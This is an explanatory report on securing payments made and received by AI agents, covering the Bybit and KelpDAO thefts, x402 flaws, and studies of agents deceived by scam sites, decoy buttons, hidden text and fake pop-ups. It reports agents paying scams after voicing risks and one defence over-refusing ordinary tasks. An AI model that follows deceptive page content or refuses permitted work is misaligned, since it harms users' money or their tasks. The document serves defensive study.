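An approval screen shows only a description of a transaction, and that description can be false. An agent can therefore have enough money, the right address and a fair price, and still approve a transaction that differs from the one described. In February 2025, a false description led to what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

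### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost more than $1.4 billion on 21 February 2025, including 401,347 ETH. It kept the money in a cold wallet, separate from the wallets it used every day. The cold wallet was a smart contract that needed signatures from at least three authorised people. They proposed and approved transactions on the website of a provider called Safe{Wallet}. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) examines the website's altered code and the transaction that took the money.

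Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the signers approved an instruction to replace the code that controlled Bybit's cold wallet. The new code gave the attackers control of the money. The signers' screens had shown a routine transfer out of the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, later said that the website was genuine and displayed the correct address and data, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

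The false display came through the wallet provider. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which promotes the wallet software, said attackers compromised a Safe developer's machine and used it to propose a "disguised malicious transaction". Outside reviewers found no flaw in the wallet's contracts or source code. Bybit says the two forensic firms it hired found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. Inspecting Bybit's computers or the wallet contract would therefore probably have revealed nothing wrong.

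Requiring three signatures gave little protection because every signer relied on the same website. A second reading of the transaction's contents, outside that website, would have shown three differences:

| Field | Routine transfer | What the signers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | One of Bybit's everyday wallets | A contract that the attackers controlled |
| Amount | The ETH that Bybit wanted to move | 0 |
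| Operation | An ordinary call | A "delegatecall", which runs another contract's code with the wallet's own authority |

These fields were in the message that the signers' own wallets received. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and did not check the message carefully. But the differences were easy to miss because the function in the data had the same form as an ordinary token transfer, and Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall in January.

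It is also unclear how much the signers' devices showed them. Some devices display the transaction's fields, while others require blind signing, in which the user approves data the device can't show in readable form. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reported that Changpeng Zhao, the former head of Binance, publicly asked whether the signers had signed blind or had failed to verify properly.

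Safe's server could also have caught the mismatch, because a signature is valid only for the exact data signed. The server received the description of the routine transfer with a signature for the altered transaction, and accepted them. Safe has since added a check that the two match, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the server now rejects mismatched proposals.

### Decoding the transaction outside the interface

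A blockchain transaction contains a destination, an amount and data. The data identifies a function in the destination contract and supplies its inputs. Decoding the data produces names and numbers that software can compare with what the user wanted. The decoder has to run outside the website that proposed the transaction, because a compromised website could display a false decoding.

Suppose a user wants to pay a supplier 250 USDC. Before the agent opens any payment page, its software saves the chain, the token, the recipient's address and the amount. When a signing request arrives, the software decodes it and checks that it calls the token's transfer function with those values. If the request calls "approve" instead, signing it would let another address take tokens later, possibly without limit. An approval moves no money by itself, so checking only the balance would not reveal it.

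People often miss such differences. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 wallet users and found that 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few checked the chain or the expiry date. Function names were the hardest part to understand. In a second study, 30 people judged simulated requests and were willing to sign a phishing request 40.0% of the time, but a legitimate transfer between blockchains only 23.3% of the time.

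Qin and Duan then built a decoder that describes each request in plain language (for example, a request to let a named contract spend up to 100 USDC) and marks its risk level. In a test with 128 experienced users, those with the decoder identified risky requests more accurately than those with an ordinary wallet screen, and reported less mental effort. The participants had no money at stake, and the study didn't test agents.

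A readable function name can still mislead, as the imitation transfer at Bybit did. An agent's software should therefore also reject any contract that is not on its approved list and any type of operation the payment doesn't need. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet contract with no general-purpose delegatecall.

### Confirming on a separate device

A hardware wallet is a small device that signs transactions away from the user's computer. It receives an unsigned transaction, asks the user to approve it and returns the signed version (Curvegrid, 2025). If the device displays the transaction's real fields, the user can detect a false description even when an attacker fully controls the computer.

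This protection depends on a readable display and a person who reads it. The signing format Safe used can show labelled fields, but it does not decode an instruction nested inside another, and the instruction that replaced Bybit's wallet code was nested in this way. When a device shows a long string of characters, the user has little to compare.

A hardware wallet also needs someone to operate it, so it suits large or unusual payments that a person will approve anyway. For smaller payments, a company could keep the key in a separate signing service with its own decoder and spending rules. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service like this, which checks transactions against set policies, might have prevented the Bybit theft.

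The service has to check a transaction before signing it. At Bybit, the attackers were able to send the final transaction to the blockchain themselves because the wallet contract accepted valid signatures from any sender. A check that ran only when Bybit submitted a transaction would not have run on this one.

### Simulating the result

Simulation runs a transaction on a copy of the blockchain, without submitting it, and shows what would change. It can reveal effects that are hard to see in the decoded data, such as a contract that takes a fee or passes tokens on to a third address.

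A simulation shows what a transaction would do, but the software still has to check whether the user wants that result. The Bybit transaction itself moved no ETH, so a simulator that listed only balance changes would have shown nothing leaving the wallet, which might have looked safer than the routine transfer. Comparing the result with the intended transfer would have exposed the problem, because the everyday wallet should have received ETH and would have received none. A simulator that also reported changes to the wallet's code would have shown directly that the code was being replaced.

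The intent given to the software has to include the expected recipient and what the user should get in return, as well as a spending limit. If a user allows an agent to spend $100 on a hotel deposit and the software checks only the limit, a simulated $100 payment to a stranger will pass. Even with the full intent, the result holds only for the blockchain state that the simulator copied, and the blockchain may change before the real transaction runs.

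### How agents respond to fraudulent websites

Many purchases begin on a web page, where an agent has to judge an offer before there is any transaction to decode. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites from reported cases and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. No real money moved, and an agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, usually a payment.

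GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived least often, in 11% of cases. The rate was 18% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23% for Kimi K3 and 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash in between. All six models completed at least 94% of tasks on legitimate sites built the same way.

The agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a wallet. One agent paid a 200-rouble fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus. It had described the terms accurately but treated the fee as an ordinary step.

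In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Agents that voiced a concern but paid anyway usually cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the important terms of a transaction before the final action. For the rouble payment, comparing the fee with the bonus would have been enough.

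When the researchers asked the same models directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scams and wrongly accused between 0% and 9% of the legitimate sites. This suggests that requiring models to answer that question before paying could help, although the researchers did not test such a requirement. In a test on three of the models, a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams reduced deception by 24 percentage points and completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the models that payments were real and irreversible reduced deception by only 1 point.

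Similar warnings helped much less in the earlier tests of false tool results, possibly because every scam site in ScamWorld shows a sign of fraud before the final step, while a false balance can look exactly like a true one. Real scams don't always show such a sign, so the warning may help less outside the benchmark. The agents also did little checking of their own. When the researchers allowed two models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

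An otherwise normal page can also contain a fake pop-up or an extra form field. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) tested both on four agent frameworks. The pop-ups succeeded in 8% to 72% of cases and the added fields in 48% to 68%. Against one framework, Skyvern, the pop-up succeeded 72% of the time when it appeared as the page loaded, but only 8% when it appeared after the agent had begun to use the page. Another framework, Agent-E, did slightly worse with the later pop-up. A developer who tests pop-ups at only one of these moments could therefore badly misjudge an agent. Software can limit the damage by refusing to submit any field that the task doesn't require.

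### When the agent and the user see different screens

Having a person watch an agent's screen is an imperfect safeguard because the person and the agent do not always see the same thing. Some agents read hidden text descriptions that apps provide for accessibility software, and others read screenshots, which can contain details that people overlook.

In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this gap on 546 tasks in 13 mobile apps. They altered the apps so that agents received misleading text and a decoy button that users would hardly notice. They used five agent frameworks with Qwen3.5-Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 E4B. Agents chose the decoy in 77.4% of tests on prepared screens and 67.2% of tests in running apps. The decoys were harmless, and none of the tests involved a payment.

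None of 195 participants noticed the faint text without help. Of the 186 who looked at screenshots, 37.1% still couldn't see it after the researchers told them where to look. Someone who approves a payment by glancing at the phone could therefore miss what misled the agent. Checking the decoded payment against the intent avoids this problem because the check doesn't depend on what misled the agent.

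More reasoning made the agents easier to mislead. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in one framework, the rate at which agents were misled in running apps rose from 43.3% at the lowest reasoning setting to 79.1% at the highest, on tasks that the apps supported. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons for longer may keep returning to the false text and treat it as evidence. They propose adding warnings to the agent's instructions, training the model further and blurring faint details in screenshots, but did not test these defences.

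### Harm from ordinary requests

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) studied agents that operate a whole desktop computer. Its benchmark, OS-Blind, contains 300 tasks in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out causes harm, for example because the website is a phishing page. An agent failed a task if it caused harm in at least one of three runs, so the reported failure rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt.

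| Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 73.0% | 48.0% |
| Phishing forms | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| Pop-ups | 94.0% | 44.0% |

The open models mostly failed more than 90% of the time. Companies have since released newer versions of all these models, but the study also found a weakness in how developers divide work between agents. When one model planned the task and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried it out in small steps, the overall failure rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. An agent told only to "type the username" has little reason to check whether the site is genuine.

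In a test of this explanation on 43 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of them when it received the user's original request and in 79.1% when it received the list of small steps instead. A developer who uses several agents should therefore pass the original request to whichever part approves the payment.

The Claude models also made nearly all their refusals at the first step and rarely reconsidered later. A payment form usually comes near the end of a task, so a safety check at the beginning will not cover it.

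### Defences against deceptive interfaces

The table shows the share of tasks that ended in a harmful or deceptive outcome. The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 50 hard OS-Blind tasks | 98% | 84% |
| Safety instruction | Claude 4.5 Opus, same tasks | 100% | 50% |
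| MirrorGuard | EvoCUA-8B, same tasks | 100% | 24% |
| Veer | Shopping and other sites, one deceptive element | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Veer | Same sites, several deceptive elements | 54.4% | 14.7% |
| Veer | Shopping tasks in the WebDecept benchmark | 37.5% | 0.3% |
| DUDE | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 200 tasks | 23.5% | 1.5% |

MirrorGuard monitors the agent's screen and reasoning and corrects the reasoning when it detects a risk. Some of its protection came from refusing too much. Ding and colleagues found that it refused 17 tasks in a separate set of 36 ordinary ones.

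Veer tries to fix the page so that the agent can finish the task safely. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, call this prospective state intervention. Suppose a shop adds a warranty to the basket of a user who asked only for a laptop. Checking out is the right action, but it would also buy the warranty. Veer compares the likely result with the user's original request, and text on the page can't expand what the user authorised. Veer then plans how to remove the warranty, carries out each step and checks that the page changed as expected before the agent continues to the checkout.

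On sites with one deceptive element, Veer raised the share of tasks that agents completed safely from 60.2% to 85.2%. Replacing its corrections with simple blocking lowered the figure to 50.0%, because many tasks stopped halfway. On WebDecept, safe completion rose only from 28.6% to 41.0%, partly because some of the scenarios can't be completed safely. Veer has access only to what the website shows the agent, so it would have had no visible reason to reject the transfer that Bybit's signers saw.

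DUDE, which Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, developed, uses a second model to judge each click before the agent makes it. Training gives that model a score of

*R* = *γ* for a correct judgement, and *R* = −*α* × *ω* × *γ* for a wrong one,

where *γ* is the model's confidence, *α* adjusts the penalty for borderline clicks and *ω* is the seriousness of the error. Approving a deceptive click has an *ω* of 10, while rejecting a legitimate one has an *ω* of 1. Without this weighting, the rate at which the model approved deceptive clicks rose from 9.75% to 27.53%. The system also turns past mistakes into written advice for the model.

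DUDE's reported reduction in deception was 53.8% overall, but the benefit varied. In the main test, the two agents other than UI-TARS fell for deceptive elements in only 2% and 4% of tasks without DUDE, mostly because they rarely clicked on anything useful. With UI-TARS, a smaller judging model eliminated deception but lowered task success from 43.5% to 35.5%, while a larger one raised task success to 58.0%. Deception fell from 25.0% to 19.4% when a closed model received only the written advice. The tests used fixed screenshots, and DUDE can't detect an exploit that leaves no visible trace on the page.

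*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 274 papers. It found that no type of defence did well on robustness, coverage, cost and scale together, and that the research covered text and code more than images.

### Reading a screen or calling a programming interface

An agent can avoid many of these problems by paying through an application programming interface (API) instead of a screen. Banks, payment companies and blockchain nodes often provide APIs, which let one program send structured requests to another. The agent's software sends the recipient, amount and currency as separate fields and receives a structured reply. This removes pop-ups, decoy buttons and faint text from the payment step, and software can compare every field with the saved intent.

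The agent still relies on the service that answers the request, the connection to it and the software that interprets the reply. In the Bybit case, Safe's server held the description of the routine transfer and passed it to the other signers through an API. An agent that called the API would have received the same false description as a person who read the website. It could have discovered the mismatch only by checking the signature against the data. A compromised data source can likewise return a false balance in a valid format.

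An API also doesn't check whether a deal is good. If an agent decides to pay 200 roubles to collect 100, a bank's API will carry out the payment correctly. Many shops have no API that an agent can use, so the agent has to read their pages to choose a product. It can still hand the payment to separate software, which takes the recipient and price limit from the user's request and treats anything the page adds, such as a warranty or an activation fee, as a new decision.

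## Confirming that incoming money has arrived

An agent that sells something has to decide when a customer has paid. If it ships goods, unlocks a file or sends a refund too early, it may lose whatever it released. A dishonest buyer may try to make an unpaid order look paid, so the agent should check with its own bank, payment company or blockchain node and ignore any proof the buyer supplies.

### Proof that comes from the buyer

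Anyone can edit a screenshot of a banking app or write an email that looks like a bank's payment notice. Even a genuine screenshot may show a transfer that the bank later rejected.

A success page is weak evidence too. After an online purchase, the payment company usually sends the buyer's browser back to a "thank you" page on the seller's site, but a browser can reach that page without a completed payment.

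The agent should look up the payment in the seller's own account with the payment company, then compare its status, amount, currency and order number with the order. A payment can be real but too small, such as $5 for a $500 order. The software should also mark each payment as used so that it can't be counted toward a second order. Many payment companies automatically notify the seller's server when a payment succeeds. The server should check the digital signature on each notice, because notices can be forged.

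### Available money that the bank can take back

Money in an account is available when the bank lets the customer spend it, and settled when the payer's bank has paid. Money from a cheque can be available long before it is settled. The FTC warns that US banks must usually make deposited money available within days, but may need weeks to discover that a cheque is fake. The bank then takes the money back from the person who deposited the cheque.

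Overpayment fraud exploits this delay. Suppose an agent sells a bicycle for $500 and the buyer sends a cheque for $1,500, apologises for the mistake and asks for the extra $1,000 back by instant transfer:

- Balance before the sale: $2,000
- After the bank credits the cheque: $2,000 + $1,500 = $3,500
- After the agent sends the refund: $3,500 − $1,000 = $2,500
- After the cheque turns out to be fake: $2,500 − $1,500 = $1,000

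The seller has lost $1,000 and the bicycle. Every balance was accurate when the agent read it, so an independent check of the balance would have found nothing wrong. The agent needed to know that the $1,500 was provisional. The FTC advises sellers not to accept a cheque for more than the price.

Software can enforce a stricter rule that refunds go back by the same route as the payment, only after the payment has settled, and never for more than the buyer paid. This also protects the seller when a buyer uses a stolen card. If an agent refunds that purchase by bank transfer, the real cardholder may later dispute the charge, and the seller will have paid the money out twice.

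When a buyer pays by card, their bank first authorises the purchase and sets the money aside. The seller collects it later, in a step called capture. An agent that reads "authorised" as "paid" may ship an order and never collect the money. The buyer can still dispute the payment after capture, but few sellers could wait 120 days before shipping, so they accept some of that risk.

### How a blockchain payment becomes final

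A new blockchain transaction first waits in a pool of pending transactions. A node can detect it there, but no money has moved, and the sender may still be able to replace it with a transaction that spends the same money elsewhere. The network then includes the transaction in a block, and the payment appears on the blockchain, but a competing version of the chain can still displace that block. The seller can treat the payment as permanent only after finality.

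Bitcoin has no fixed moment of finality. Its computers compete to add blocks and accept the chain that took the most work to produce. Each later block makes a payment harder to remove, because an attacker has to build a replacement chain that overtakes the existing one. Satoshi Nakamoto's 2008 paper *Bitcoin: A Peer-to-Peer Electronic Cash System* gives the probability that an attacker eventually succeeds:

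*P* = 1 − Σ [*λ*^*k* × *e*^(−*λ*) ÷ *k*!] × [1 − (*q* ÷ *p*)^(*z* − *k*)], summed from *k* = 0 to *z*.

Here *q* is the attacker's share of the network's computing power, *p* is everyone else's share, and *z* is the number of confirmations. The attacker secretly produces *k* blocks while the others produce *z*, and *λ* = *z* × *q* ÷ *p* is the average value of *k*. An attacker who is *z* − *k* blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability (*q* ÷ *p*)^(*z* − *k*).

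With 10% of the computing power, the attacker's chances are:

| Confirmations | Probability of reversal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 20.46% |
| 2 | 5.10% |
| 3 | 1.32% |
| 4 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 0.09% |
| 6 | 0.02% |

The paper counts the blocks added after the one that contains the payment. Many wallets count that block too, so six confirmations in such a wallet correspond to five in the table. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so six confirmations take roughly an hour.

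These probabilities apply only if someone is attacking the payment, so they don't mean that a fifth of all payments with one confirmation disappear. They also assume that the attacker keeps 10% of the power and never gives up, whatever the cost. To keep the risk below 0.1%, a seller needs five confirmations against such an attacker, but 24 against one with 30%. An attacker with more than half the power will always succeed eventually. In 2018, an attack of this kind on Bitcoin Gold, a smaller offshoot of Bitcoin, cost exchanges about $18 million.

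Software faults can also make the calculation unreliable. In March 2013, a bug split Bitcoin's chain in two. The merchant OKPAY had confirmed a $10,000 deposit on the version that the network then abandoned, and the customer was able to spend the same bitcoin again. An agent should stop accepting large payments when it learns that the chain has split, even if the usual number of confirmations has passed.

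Ethereum has a defined point of finality. Participants called validators lock up ETH as a deposit and vote on blocks. A block normally becomes final after about 15 minutes, and reversing it would cost validators at least a third of all the ETH on deposit. An agent can request the latest finalised block from a node and check that the payment is in that block or an earlier one. This is better than waiting a fixed 15 minutes, because finality can take longer when the network has problems. The check still depends on the node, which could return wrong information if it is faulty or compromised.

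Other chains need different waits. Avalanche's documentation, for example, gives a time to finality of about one second.

Even after a transaction is final, the agent has to check that it succeeded, that the token's contract address is correct, and that the full amount reached the seller's address. Ethereum also records failed transactions, and a worthless token can have the same name as a real one.

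### Verifying and settling an x402 payment

The x402 protocol lets software pay for a single web request, often less than a cent. Waiting 15 minutes would defeat the purpose of such a purchase, so sellers are tempted to deliver before the wait is over. Most sellers rely on an outside service called a facilitator. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the facilitator verifies that the buyer's payment message is valid and settles the payment by submitting it to the blockchain.

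Suppose an agent buys a weather forecast for 0.01 USDC:

1. The seller's server replies to the request with a price, a token and a recipient.
2. The agent signs a payment message and repeats the request with the message attached.
3. The facilitator verifies the message, including the amount and the recipient.
4. The server prepares the forecast.
5. The facilitator settles the payment.
6. The server sends the forecast.

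In x402's own description of these steps, the facilitator waits for the blockchain to confirm the payment before the server delivers. Some sellers' software delivers after step 3 instead.

*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares verification and settlement to authorisation and capture on a card. Unlike with a card, though, no bank sets the buyer's money aside. The buyer may have enough USDC at step 3 and spend it elsewhere before step 5, or the payment message may expire while the server is working. If the seller has already delivered, it bears the loss from this check-to-use gap.

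### How often sellers delivered without payment

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, ran more than 25,000 payment requests across 48 configurations. When the facilitator was honest but the server delivered before the payment was final, up to 5.18% of requests received the service even though the payment was later reversed. The rate reached 100% when the facilitator falsely reported that payments had settled.

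The 5.18% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. It comes from a model with a preset 5% chance of reversal and an added delay of 400 milliseconds, so the result largely reflects that preset chance. The public test network used for comparison showed no natural reversals.

Wang and colleagues measured real x402 settlement transactions from October to December 2025 and found that 1.99% failed on Base and 0.018% failed on Solana. On Base, 56.2% of the failures involved a payment message that someone had already used or cancelled, and 38.5% involved a buyer without enough money. The blockchain doesn't show whether the sellers had already delivered, so these figures don't measure how often sellers delivered without being paid.

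The risk is greater when the price depends on the work done, as when a seller charges for AI-generated text by length. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, tested such a service from the company Thirdweb. In one test, the service delivered text for all 50 requests but only four payments settled, leaving 97.76% of the value unpaid. The service had checked each request against the same spending allowance, which was too small to cover them all. In another test, the facilitator would verify more requests than its limit allowed it to settle, and only five of 50 deliveries were paid for.

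A server can also deliver several times for one payment. The blockchain accepts each payment message only once, but the server may not record that it has already used the message. In the worst round of Li and colleagues' test on a public endpoint, one payment produced 248 deliveries. Ling and colleagues saw duplicate deliveries in 3 of 50 rounds with Coinbase's live facilitator and their own shop. In *Exploiting the Two-Phase Gap in the x402 Protocol for Autonomous AI Payments*, Hwang and Choi (2026) found that two of seven services were open to this kind of reuse.

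The signed message also doesn't identify the item the buyer is paying for. In all 100 rounds of another test by Ling and colleagues, a payment for one item unlocked a different item with the same price. The seller still received the money, but a buyer could get something that was sold out or restricted.

Some facilitators themselves report payments incorrectly. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators against eight security rules. Together, these facilitators handled 99% of the x402 transactions the researchers observed. Each broke at least one rule, and the researchers found 31 vulnerabilities. One facilitator reported verification and settlement as successful without ensuring that the buyer had enough money. For a valuable sale, the seller should therefore look up the transaction on the blockchain as well as reading the facilitator's reply.

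The opposite mistake happens too. A facilitator may stop waiting and report a failure shortly before the blockchain confirms the payment. A seller that trusts the report will refuse a customer who has paid, and the customer's agent may pay again.

### Remedies and the maintainers' response

The most direct remedy is to wait for the payment to settle before delivering. For AI-generated text, Ling and colleagues suggest holding the finished text on the server until then. The seller can still lose the cost of producing it, but a buyer who doesn't pay gets nothing. For expensive work, they propose first moving the maximum price into an escrow contract, then paying the seller the actual cost and returning the rest to the buyer.

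Waiting for more confirmations also reduces unpaid deliveries. In Li and colleagues' model, with a new block every two seconds, three confirmations reduced them to the lowest level the test could measure. The median time from delivery to finality rose from 1.6 seconds with no confirmations to 6.0 seconds with three and 25.1 seconds with twelve. The researchers recommend basing the wait on the value of the sale and the stability of the chain.

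Several of the other problems need better record-keeping:

- **Reused payments:** the server records the payment and the item before it delivers, and rejects the payment if it appears again. This eliminated duplicates in Li and colleagues' local tests.
- **Wrong item:** the buyer signs a description of the request along with the amount, so the payment is valid only for that request.
- **Settlement limits:** the server refuses new requests when the facilitator can't settle them, instead of delivering for free.
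- **Saved copies:** the server tells web caches not to store paid content. Without that instruction, one common cache gave the content to all 1,000 unpaid requests in Li and colleagues' test. With it, none received it.

Ling and colleagues combined several defences, including a cap on each session and payment in instalments as the text is produced. None of 500 attack attempts succeeded, and the defences added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request. They don't solve the wrong-item problem, which requires changing the signed message.

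Li and colleagues reported their findings privately to Coinbase, and Ling and colleagues reported theirs to Coinbase and Thirdweb. Wang and colleagues contacted 14 of the 15 facilitators' operators. By 6 February 2026, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them. In March, the developers of x402's software updated it to store recent Solana payments for 120 seconds so that it can catch duplicates, which Ling and colleagues describe as a partial fix.

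The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token* (2026) reports that the security firm V12 has since found 25 more flaws, three of them critical. One let a facilitator accept a Solana transaction that moved no tokens as a valid payment. The x402 Foundation, which now maintains the software, fixed all three critical flaws on 18 August. As of 23 October, neither the foundation nor V12 had publicly reported an attack that used the flaws. But the foundation had not published a security advisory for them either, so sellers who rely on automatic alerts would not have known to update. A seller should check which version its facilitator runs.

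### What to read and how long to wait

A seller's settings can undo these precautions. thirdweb's software lets the seller treat a payment as complete once it has been simulated, submitted or confirmed. Confirmation is the default, and an agent that sells anything valuable should keep it, since a simulated payment has moved no money. OKX offers one mode that waits for confirmation and another that replies immediately, and recommends the first for high-value sales.

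The agent's software also has to read the reply correctly, because receiving a reply doesn't mean the payment settled. Coinbase's *settle payment* documentation specifies a "success" field that shows whether it did. According to Binance's *Settle Payment*, its service waits about 20 seconds and then returns "pending" if the blockchain hasn't confirmed the payment. The seller's software must then keep checking until it gets a definite result, and should release nothing in the meantime.

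The table gives reasonable starting points for different payments. The waits for reversible payments matter most before a refund or another irreversible action.

| Incoming payment | What to read | Where to read it | How long to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque (US) | Whether the payer's bank has paid, not the available balance | The seller's bank, which may need to contact the payer's bank | Until the bank confirms payment, possibly weeks |
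| Card | A captured payment for the right order and amount | The seller's account with its payment company | Until capture; a dispute remains possible, usually for 120 days |
| US batch transfer from the buyer | A posted credit | The bank's transaction list | Five banking days, the period for reversing an error |
| Wire or instant transfer | A completed credit, not a payment notice | The bank's transaction list | Until the credit appears |
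| Bitcoin | The amount, the seller's address and the confirmations | A node the seller trusts | Six confirmations for a large sale, about an hour |
| Ethereum | A successful transfer of the right token in a finalised block | A node the seller trusts | Until finality, normally about 15 minutes |
| x402, small purchase | Successful settlement and an unused payment | The facilitator and the seller's own records | Until the blockchain confirms it, usually seconds |
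| x402, valuable purchase | The same, plus the transaction itself | The facilitator and a separate node | Until finality on the chain used |

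## Choosing sources that do not fail together

An agent that checks a payment on a blockchain depends on the node it queries. Querying a second node helps only if the two are unlikely to be wrong together. In April 2026, attackers stole about $292 million from a system that read several nodes, because the only nodes they left running gave the same false answer.

### The KelpDAO theft

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ETH its holders have deposited to earn rewards. The token exists on several blockchains, and a bridge moves it between them. When a holder sends rsETH from a blockchain called Unichain to Ethereum, the bridge takes the tokens out of use on Unichain and releases the same number from a reserve on Ethereum. The bridge's contract on Ethereum can't read Unichain, so it relies on an outside party to report the transfer.

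KelpDAO's bridge used LayerZero, a system that carries messages between blockchains. Each application on LayerZero chooses one or more verifiers, services that read the blockchain where a message originates through nodes and sign a statement of what happened there. KelpDAO's bridge required only one verifier, which LayerZero Labs ran.

LayerZero (2026) describes the theft in an incident report published a month later. Attackers had gained control of two of the company's own nodes. On 18 April, these nodes sent the verifier a false report of a transfer, while giving correct answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools. The verifier normally also read nodes from an outside provider, but the attackers made those unavailable, so it relied entirely on the two compromised nodes and signed a statement that the transfer was real. The bridge accepted the statement and released 116,500 rsETH.

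Mandiant and CrowdStrike, two security firms that LayerZero hired, attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence. They attribute it with medium confidence to the group that LayerZero also holds responsible for the Bybit theft. In both cases, the signatures were genuine but the signers had received false information.

The security company OpenZeppelin reports that the thieves deposited 89,567 of the rsETH in the lending protocol Aave and borrowed $190 million against it. In *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, yyctrader reports that the verifier signed two more forged transfers, worth over $100 million, but KelpDAO had paused its contracts by then.

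Several safeguards worked as designed and still didn't prevent the loss. The verifier's keys stayed secret, and the contract checked the signature correctly. The verifier waited for confirmations before signing, but its nodes were reporting a transfer that never happened and could report it as confirmed too. A longer wait would not have helped. A second required verifier, run by another company with its own nodes, would have had no record of the transfer and would not have signed.

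### The dispute over the single verifier

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, called it a direct result of the single-verifier setup. The company said it had advised KelpDAO to use several verifiers and that KelpDAO had chosen one anyway.

KelpDAO replied that one verifier was LayerZero's documented default. It said LayerZero had never recommended a specific change in the channel the two teams had shared since January 2024, according to Unchained. In May, KelpDAO published screenshots in which a person it identified as a LayerZero employee approved the setup. It also cited public data showing that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active applications required only one verifier, according to yyctrader.

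LayerZero (2026) apologised on 8 May for communicating poorly and admitted that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) described this as a marked change of tone. But the incident report ten days later again put some of the responsibility on KelpDAO, saying that it had reduced the number of verifiers its bridge required from two to one.

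Outsiders have not settled the question. Unchained reports that the researcher Banteg could not prove which setup KelpDAO first deployed, but observed that LayerZero's default was the same setup LayerZero had criticised in its statement. Both companies' accounts may be partly true, because an application on LayerZero chooses its verifiers separately for each pair of blockchains. The 47% figure shows that the setup was common, but not whether LayerZero had warned KelpDAO about it.

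Whoever chose the setting, anyone could have read it on the blockchain before trusting the bridge with money, according to *Lessons Not Learned* (2026), a study of 72 bridge incidents with $3.52 billion in reported losses. The study also finds that early losses came mainly from faulty code, but since 2023 most have come from how people set up and ran bridges. A review of KelpDAO's code would therefore have been the wrong test. The owner of an agent that uses a bridge should find out how many verifiers the bridge requires and who runs them.

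LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any application that relies on it alone. It also requires agreement among nodes from different providers, hosting services and regions. LayerZero's *Ongoing Security Updates* (2026) announced in June that the default would become at least three verifiers, all of which must agree. By 10 July, the change was complete on all but about 0.5% of routes, according to LayerZero's *Ongoing Security Updates 7/10* (2026).

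The new default doesn't affect applications that have chosen their own settings, and an application can still rely on a single verifier from another company. KelpDAO decided to leave LayerZero for its competitor Chainlink.

### When two sources are really one

In its first statement, LayerZero called the two compromised nodes "independent" because they ran on separate groups of servers with no direct connection. That separation protects against a hardware failure in one group, but it gave little protection against the attackers. LayerZero ran both groups and one intrusion reached both, so the two nodes amounted to a single source for detecting a forgery.

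Two readings can share a weakness in many ways:

| First reading | Second reading | What could make both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A node's answer | Another node run by the same company | An intrusion or bad update at that company |
| A balance from a node provider | A wallet app that uses the same provider | A fault at the provider |
| A node at one company | A node at another company, with the same software | A bug in the software |
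| A bank balance from a data service | Accounting software that uses the same service | A failed import |
| An emailed invoice | An email reply confirming it | A thief with access to the supplier's mailbox |

Shared software has caused failures without any attacker. In November 2020, a bug in older versions of Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, put nodes at the provider Infura out of sync with the rest of the network. Many wallets and applications depended on Infura, and the exchange Binance paused ETH withdrawals. An agent that compared two applications could have found them in agreement simply because both used Infura.

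LayerZero's documentation now ranks the differences to look for between verifiers by importance. Different operators come first, then different infrastructure, verification methods (one verifier might read nodes while another checks a cryptographic proof) and legal jurisdictions.

A developer can apply the same test to an agent's tools by tracing each answer back to the company and server that produced it. If a vendor won't disclose where its data comes from, the developer should assume it shares a source with the others.

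### When a source does not answer

When a server is unavailable, much software switches to another. This is sensible for loading a web page, but in the KelpDAO case it let the attackers remove the sources that would have contradicted them. The verifier needed less evidence than usual to approve a transfer during an outage.

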